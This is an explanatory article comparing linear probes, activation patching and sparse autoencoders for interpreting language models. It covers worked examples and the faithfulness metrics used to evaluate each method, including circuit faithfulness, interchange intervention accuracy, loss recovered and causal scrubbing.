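# Probing, activation patching and dictionary learning compared: faithfulness, cost and scale

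## What do probing, activation patching and dictionary learning do?

Probing, activation patching and dictionary learning are methods for studying what a language model computes as it turns input text into output text. They belong to interpretability, the part of AI research concerned with how trained models work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's mechanistic branch as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work that out from the numbers the model computes while producing its output. They then check how faithful their explanation is, usually by changing those numbers.

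A competent model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) introduces patching with nearly the same sentence, using the Colosseum as the contrasting case. The pair illustrates probing and dictionary learning equally well.

### From text to logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Eiffel Tower prompt has eight tokens if each word is one token, though a real tokenizer may well split "Eiffel". The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities,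 and the probabilities at the last position determine the next word. "Paris" is the most probable next token if its logit at the last position, the word "of", is higher than the logits of "Rome" and every other token.

Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues' equations for layer l are:

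h′_l = h_{l−1} + Attn_l(h_{l−1})

h_l = h′_l + MLP_l(h′_l)

The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier blocks have added. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to talk about one component's contribution, and to remove or replace it.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Information moves between positions only through attention heads, and only from earlier positions to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector over "bar" cannot depend on which kind of bar it is, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.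 Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower prompt, the vector over the opening "The" contains no information about the landmark, and one or more heads must carry information from "Tower" towards "of".

The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ expands the vector into a wider space and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the wide vector is a neuron, with its own input weights (a row of W₁) and output vector (a column of W₂). The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Many newer models use a gated version of this block (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), but the idea of a neuron still applies.

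An "activation" is any of these vectors at one layer and one token position, whether from the residual stream, a head's output or an MLP. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use any of the methods, because they all need access to activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can interpret some neurons by noting which text makes each one active, but other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A researcher who saw this neuron become active on "Tower" would learn almost nothing.

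The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in very small networks. A feature is some property of the input, such as "this landmark is in Paris". A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A model could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference. If two features have directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, an activation that contains only the first feature, at strength a, still has a component a(u₁·u₂) along the second direction, so the second feature looks faintly present. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs, such interference is rare, and a nonlinear function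 can filter it out when it is small.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress a vector x of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When a network has two dimensions for five features that are present most of the time, it stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When the features are rare, it stores more than two, so they are not all at right angles. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

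The difficulty is more basic in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something by itself.

Researchers train a linear probe to find one direction in activation space for a property they chose beforehand, and a dictionary to find thousands of directions without choosing the properties in advance. Both methods assume that a model represents at least some properties as directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Patching whole activations does not depend on this assumption.

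### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. For a property that either holds or does not, the probe computes

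p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the property holds. Given N examples with labels y equal to 1 or 0, training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is large when the probe puts high probability on the wrong label. The language model's own weights stay frozen. For properties with more than two values, Alain and Bengio use softmax(Wh + b) instead. In either case the training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minimum in which to get stuck.

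For the Eiffel Tower, a researcher might choose the property "this landmark is in Paris". She writes a few hundred prompts about landmarks in Paris and elsewhere, runs them through the model, and saves the residual stream at layer 15 over the last token of each landmark's name. She then fits w and b on a training set that excludes the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. This gives her a direction, a threshold and an accuracy on held-out landmarks. Suppose the probe gives p = 0.97 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.04 for the Colosseum. She can conclude that a simple classifier can separate the two using the activation at layer 15. She can also repeat the process at every layer to see where in the model the property becomes easy to read.

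Finding a direction with a probe does not show whether the model uses it. The information might be left over from earlier processing, and no later component may use it. The probe may also have picked up something that correlates with the property. If every landmark outside Paris in the training set is also outside France, a probe for "French" scores as well as a probe for "Paris", and separating them would require examples from Lyon and Marseille. Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability. That is partly a matter of definition, but the reason is sound, because reading an activation cannot show what the model would have done if the activation had been different.

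### Patching an activation

Activation patching makes the activation different. The basic experiment takes three runs of the model.

1. In the original run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher records its logits at the last position.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher saves the activations as well as the logits.
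3. In the patched run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but at one chosen component, layer and position the researcher overwrites the activation with the value saved from the Colosseum run. Everything downstream then proceeds from the altered value.

The usual measure of the outcome is the logit difference,

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a component that raises all city names by the same amount leaves it unchanged. To compare across prompts, researchers put the effect on a common scale:

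effect = (LD_original − LD_patched) / (LD_original − LD_counterfactual).

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it moved the model all the way to its Colosseum behaviour. Suppose LD is 6 in the original run and −4 in the counterfactual run. Patching the residual stream over the last token of the landmark's name at layer 10 lowers LD to −2, an effect of 8/10, or 0.8. Patching the same position at layer 30 leaves LD at 5.5, an effect of only 0.05. This suggests that the heads between those layers have by then moved the relevant information elsewhere, probably towards "of". Researchers normally repeat the patched run over many layers and positions and plot the effects as a grid. They can also patch smaller pieces, such as one head's output or one neuron. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

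Zhang and Nanda define the experiment the other way round. They insert Eiffel Tower activations into the Colosseum run and measure how far this restores the answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call that direction denoising and the opposite one noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. A related technique, ablation, needs no second prompt. The researcher sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset and sees what the model can no longer do.

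The results of patching depend on the counterfactual prompt because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum picks out components that handle the landmark. Swapping "city" for "country", which makes "France" the competing answer, picks out components that determine which fact about the landmark the model should supply. Patching a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as promoting place names in general, has no effect in either experiment, however much the model relies on that component.

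The researcher also would not learn what the patched activation contains. When she replaces the whole vector over the landmark's name, she changes the city from Paris to Rome, but also the country from France to Italy, the material from iron to stone and the century from the nineteenth to the first. The effect of 0.8 is the combined effect of these changes, so it shows that something at that position affects the answer, but not which property does or in what form the model stores it.

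### Training a sparse autoencoder

With dictionary learning, nobody has to name a property or a contrasting prompt at the outset. Researchers collect a large number of activations from one place in the model, say the residual stream at layer 15 on a broad sample of text. They then train a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on the activations of small language models. In its standard form it computes

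z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and σ is usually ReLU or a variant. The vector z has more entries than x, with twice as many in some of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries and typically 16 to 128 times as many according to Zhang and colleagues. Each entry of z is a latent. Its encoder weights are a row of W_enc, and its decoder direction is a column of W_dec.

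The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a network this wide could pass x through almost unchanged and not decompose it. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making z any sparser. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

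Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The comparison is apt because each latent computes ReLU(w·x + b), which is a probe's formula, σ(w·x + b), with ReLU in place of the sigmoid. SAE training doesn't specify what each latent should detect, so the labels have to be added afterwards. A person or another language model reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues score these descriptions by having a language model use them to predict the latent's activation on other text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rightly treat a description as a hypothesis that must be tested on passages that should activate the latent and on near misses that should not.

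On the last token of "Eiffel Tower", an SAE with 65,000 latents might have 60 active. The researcher might find that the strongest include latents she has labelled "landmarks in Paris", "tall metal structures" and "end of a proper name". On the Colosseum prompt, the proper-name latent is active again, but latents labelled "ancient Rome" and "stadiums" replace the other two. This description is much more detailed than one probability or one effect size, and she did not have to think of these concepts beforehand.

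It does not show her whether the model uses the "landmarks in Paris" latent to produce "Paris". She may not find such a latent at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that nothing guarantees that a dictionary contains a the concept she is looking for. If the latent exists but stays at zero on this prompt, the information may still be present, either in a more specific latent for the Eiffel Tower that activates instead or in the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

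In practice researchers combine the methods. Cunningham and colleagues patch along chosen latents only, replacing x with

x′ = x + Σ (z̄_j − z_j) d_j,

where z̄_j is the value of latent j on the counterfactual prompt, d_j is its decoder direction, and the sum runs over the chosen latents. The researcher could thus swap "landmarks in Paris" for "ancient Rome", leave the metal alone, and see whether the answer changes. She could do much the same with the direction w from her probe. Either experiment is an intervention, and what it shows about cause and effect comes from the patching. The table describes each method on its own.

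| Method | Needs labels? | Needs a counterfactual? | Intervenes or observes? | Reusable across questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for every training example | No | Observes | Only for the property it was trained on; a new property needs a new probe |
| Activation patching | No, but the researcher must name the competing answers | Yes, except when ablating | Intervenes | No; a new question needs new prompts and new runs |
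| Sparse autoencoder | Not for training; descriptions come afterwards | No | Observes | Yes, for activations from the same place in the same model |

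## What does faithfulness mean, and how is it measured?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. People could judge faithfulness by eye only if they already understood the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor users' performance can measure faithfulness.

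They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so the two will always diverge on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs. The measures in this section all give a degree of faithfulness, but they measure different things.

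### Presence, use and completeness

The researcher with the Eiffel Tower prompt could make three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the activation over "Tower" contains the information that the landmark is in Paris. The second is that the model uses this information to produce "Paris". The third is that certain heads and MLPs pass the information along and nothing else affects the answer.

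An accurate probe supports the claim that information about the city is present. Patching can support the claim that the model uses it, though patching the whole vector does not isolate the city's effect. To test completeness, the researcher needs roughly the reverse experiment, in which she keeps what her account includes, disrupts everything else, and checks that the model behaves as before. Patching only the activation she already had in mind would not reveal other heads that may also promote "Paris" or work against it.

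### Circuits: f, CPR and CMD

Researchers test a circuit by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, usually by replacing it with activations from a counterfactual prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Suppose m(N) = 4 for the full model N, and m(∅) = −1. A circuit that scores 3 has f = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit that scores 5 has f = 6/5 = 1.2, so it gives "Paris" a larger lead over "Rome" than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit omits components that reduce the correct answer's lead.

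Whether 1.2 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help with a task and for finding every component that affects it in either direction. They therefore use two scores, both integrated over circuit size k, the proportion of the model's edges (connections between components) that the circuit includes:

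CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with circuit performance and has no ceiling. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from the full model, so its best value is 0. At a given size, a circuit with f = 1 contributes 1 to CPR and 0 to CMD. A circuit with f = 1.2 contributes 1.2 to CPR, which is better, but 0.2 to CMD, which is worse. A circuit with f = 0.8 also contributes 0.2 to CMD because it is just as far from the full model.

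In practice, MIB evaluates f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Half of the total weight therefore falls between 50% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CMD of about 0.75, and MIB's randomly chosen circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that needs 1% of the edges to match the model has a CMD less than 0.01 higher than one that needs 0.1%, although a circuit ten times as large is much harder to understand. A low CMD is good evidence that a method ranks components sensibly, but weak evidence that the resulting circuit is small.

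Circuit size matters because the full model is itself a circuit with f = 1. For this reason, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* separately tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it and whether it contains anything superfluous. f also captures only the behaviour that m measures. If m is the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", a circuit can match the gap exactly while ranking some third word above both. Like any patching result, f depends on the choice of counterfactual prompt.

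### Variables: interchange intervention accuracy

A circuit with a high f shows where the computation happens, but not what the components compute. To test a claim about what they compute, researchers write down a small algorithm that they think the model follows, called a high-level causal model. They then make the same change in the algorithm and in the language model, and compare the results.

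Mueller and colleagues do this for two-digit addition. Their algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if the sum is ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Suppose a researcher thinks two particular directions in the residual stream hold the carry.

1. On the original prompt, 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. On the counterfactual prompt, 30 + 47, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.
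3. In the algorithm, she keeps the digits of 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0. The algorithm now outputs 32.
4. In the language model, she runs 17 + 25 and overwrites only those two directions with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, the pair counts as a match.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same output. This test is demanding because neither prompt would normally produce the expected answer, 32. If the model still answers 42, the patch has not changed the carry. If it answers 77, the two directions encode far more than the carry.

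Half of MIB's counterfactuals for this task are random sums. About half of those leave the carry unchanged, so the right answer after the patch is the original answer. The other half of the counterfactuals always require a change. A patch with no effect would be right on about a quarter of the pairs, so an IIA of 0.3 means very little. MIB also drops pairs on which the model gets either sum wrong, so its IIA covers only sums the model gets right.

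A high IIA can also mislead if the method for locating the variable is flexible enough. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition in which teams submitted new methods to MIB, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) warn that nonlinear maps from activations to features can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. Such a map could compute the carry from the digits itself, and the researcher would wrongly credit the model with that step, a problem that also arises with probes.

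### Dictionaries: explained variance and loss recovered

The simplest check on a sparse autoencoder is how close its reconstruction x̂ comes to the activation x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula, where E is an average over activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The score weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how much that direction affects the output.

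A second measure brings in the model's behaviour. Researchers splice the reconstruction into the model in place of the activation, let the later layers run, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures for SAEs, define

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If the three are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, loss recovered is (2.2 − 12.0)/(2.0 − 12.0) = 0.98.

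The baseline inflates that score. Setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the lost performance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale. Yet with the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

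A more basic limitation of both measures is that they depend only on x̂, not on how the SAE divides it into latents. Two dictionaries with the same reconstructions get the same scores even if one consists of recognisable features and the other of arbitrary fragments. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. They regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

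### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) attempts to test a whole account at once, whereas the tests so far each examine a circuit, a variable or a reconstruction. The researcher states which components matter, what each one represents, and how they connect. The algorithm then replaces activations in every way the account implies should make no difference.

Suppose the account is that one head copies the landmark's city to the last position, a later MLP turns it into the next word, and nothing else matters. The head's output on the Eiffel Tower prompt should then be interchangeable with its output on "The Louvre is in the city of", since the city is the same. Components that the account omits should work equally well with activations from a random prompt. Causal scrubbing makes these swaps from the output back towards the input, drawing new prompts along the way,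 so a single run can combine activations from dozens of prompts. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood Research scores the result on a scale where 100% is the untouched model's loss and 0% is the loss when the correct labels are shuffled at random.

Their first test was a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They believed that some of its heads check whether the sequence opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while another checks the nesting. When they specified how the model computes the opening-and-count check, the account recovered 88% of performance. Specifying the nesting check instead gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. Adding detail lowers the score because it permits more replacements, and the account can fail at each one.

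The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The usual simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Researchers raised this to 86% by adding several more paths for information to the account.

A high score does not prove an account correct. Like a probe, scrubbing cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the dataset. An account can also score too high if it leaves out components that suppress the right answer, since scrambling those components may improve the model's performance. Some months later, one of the researchers wrote of the low scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Looking back, an author still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. But the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research,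 and the author now recommended judging techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true circuit or features of a real language model, so none of these scores can be checked against them. Researchers can instead test the scores on models they build to have known circuits or features.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to implement circuits chosen beforehand. An existing tool can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero and the result looks nothing like a trained model. Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers with three penalties. The first applies to wrong answers. The second applies when patching a component has a different effect from the matching change in the intended algorithm. The third applies when patching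 a component outside the circuit changes the output. Without the third penalty, components outside the circuit still influenced the answer.

A method for finding circuits can then be scored by whether it ranks the true edges above the others. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5. These models are tiny and perform one task each. The largest, for a sentence-completion problem with two names, has six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Setting components outside the circuit to zero also affects the output, so even these circuits may not be entirely correct. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will not give faithful results on large models. Ruling out methods in this way is the safest use of the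 benchmark.

To test SAEs, researchers generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. After training an SAE on these activations, they looked for the decoder direction closest to each true one. In their simplest setting, three of four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and add properties that real features probably have, such as hierarchy, where a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when "dog" is. They score both how well the SAE's directions match the true ones and whether its latents are active at the right times. Because the linear representation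 hypothesis holds in this data by construction, failure counts against an SAE design, but a design that succeeds may still do poorly on a real model.

Known answers can also expose bad measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a perfect dictionary for the same synthetic data, with the true directions and the exact activations, and scored it with an adapted version of SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal. This measure tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as one between profession and gender, from a biased probe. The adapted version ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

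### Why the scores do not share a scale

A probe's accuracy, a circuit's f and an SAE's explained variance can all be 0.9, but the number means something different each time.

| Measure | A score of 0 | A score of 1 | Intervenes? | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Every label wrong; guessing gives 0.5 on two balanced classes | Every held-out label right | No | Presence of one property |
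| Circuit f | Same logit difference as the fully ablated model | Same logit difference as the full model; higher scores are possible | Yes | Completeness, for one behaviour |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Never matches the algorithm | Always matches the algorithm | Yes | Use of one variable |
| Explained variance | No better than the average activation | Exact reconstruction | No | How much of the activation the dictionary keeps |
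| Loss recovered | As bad as setting the activation to zero | Same loss as the original model | Yes | How much of what the model uses the dictionary keeps |

The scores can also vary independently. Suppose the difference between Paris and other cities makes up 1% of the variance at layer 15. An SAE could discard that difference and still explain 99% of the variance, while a probe trained on the original activations could separate the cities perfectly. A circuit running through layer 15 could have f = 1 because it passes on the original activations, even if the researcher doesn't know how they represent the city. These results are compatible, and comparing the scores doesn't show which method is better.

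A fair comparison has to test each method's finding with the same experiment. The researcher can take the direction from a probe, a few chosen latents from an SAE, and the whole vector from ordinary patching. She can then patch each at the same layer and position, using the same prompt pairs, and count how often the model gives the predicted answer on pairs she did not use for training. MIB's test for variables works this way for SAE latents, single neurons and several kinds of learned direction, but its baselines do not include an ordinary probe.

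A fair comparison also requires giving the methods equal supervision. MIB uses the same kind of labelled data to choose among SAE latents and among neurons, but its strongest baseline, distributed alignment search, learns the directions themselves from that data. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat that baseline's results as a target for unsupervised methods. Circuits need to be compared at equal size, so MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, which lets it measure coarse and fine circuits in the same way.

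Random variation can be larger than the remaining differences between scores. Chanin ran SAEBench's measures five times on one unchanged SAE, altering only the random seed. For Spurious Correlation Removal with 500 deleted latents, the average score was 0.351, and two single-run scores would have to differ by 0.086 before one could trust the difference. Computing time is harder to equalise, and Arad and colleagues did not attempt it in their competition, so two methods with the same score there may have needed very different amounts of computing time.

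## What can a probe show about a model?

High probe accuracy shows that a classifier can decode a property from a layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses that property. The difference is clear in a model small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the activation at some layer is two numbers, h = (s, t), which both equal 1 when the landmark is in Paris and −1 when it is in Rome. Later layers don't use s, and compute the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as LD = 5t. A probe trained on s alone classifies every landmark correctly. The Eiffel Tower prompt gives h = (1, 1) and LD = 5, and the Colosseum prompt gives h = (−1, −1) and LD = −5. Patching the Colosseum's value of s into the Eiffel Tower run gives h = (−1, 1), and LD is still 5, so the effect is 0. Patching t instead gives h = (1, −1) and LD = −5, an effect of 1.

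The problem remains if the probe is given both numbers. They predict the label equally well, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight, and w points along (1, 1). Patching along that direction has an effect of 1, but only because it changes t as well as s. If t were slightly noisy and s were not, the probe would put most of its weight on s, which has no effect on the output. Real models probably contain many numbers like s, because blocks add to the residual stream without overwriting it.

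### Control tasks

Early critics of probing worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, relying little on what the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using about 40,000 sentences. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

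| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used this as a shortcut. Probing an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors still gave 96.3% accuracy, so most of the accuracy does not depend on anything ELMo learned about context.

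Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label, R is the activation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never below H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. The best probe gives the tightest bound, and on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

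One study estimated how much grammatical information the activations of BERT, an early transformer, contain, and compared this with baselines that had access only to each word's identity. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their framework, which is that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. This is because BERT computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed function, and two different sentences almost never produce identical activations. By the same argument, a powerful enough classifier could get "Paris" from the words "Eiffel Tower" without any language model. Processing can only make information easier to extract,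 so a probe is informative about the model only if something limits what the probe can compute. A linear probe is a reasonable limit, since attention heads and neurons also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. On this point, Hewitt and Liang's practice seems better than Pimentel and colleagues' advice.

Later work found other ways to limit the probe, and some faults in control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A complicated probe increases the count, so researchers need not tune its size by hand. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt to make the language model output the labels itself. The method scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the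 least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The likely fault is the assumption that the probe must learn random labels on its own, when the language model's representations can also help.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied outperformed this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

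High selectivity is weaker evidence that an activation encodes a property than Barez and colleagues take it to be, because a probe meant to detect "French" would be just as selective if it had learned "Paris" instead. Hewitt and Liang's control would also add little to the landmark experiment, where no test landmark appears in the training set. Memorising random labels for the training landmarks would not help the probe label new ones, so control accuracy would be at chance whatever the probe had learned.

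### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by deleting the property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the classifier's directions from the activations by projection. They repeated this on what was left until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

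| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

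A probe can easily detect where phrases start from BERT's representations, but removing that information does not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample.

The phrase result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when information about phrase starts was removed, and to 56.2% when information about phrase ends was removed. Removing random directions instead left it at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries in the task it was trained on.

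A large effect is harder to interpret than no effect. Removing the 45-class tags took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which also removed anything correlated with the tags. Elazar and colleagues then supplied the correct tags and retrained the output layer, which brought accuracy back to 92.7%. This suggests that the missing tags account for the drop in accuracy, but the retraining could also have repaired other losses.

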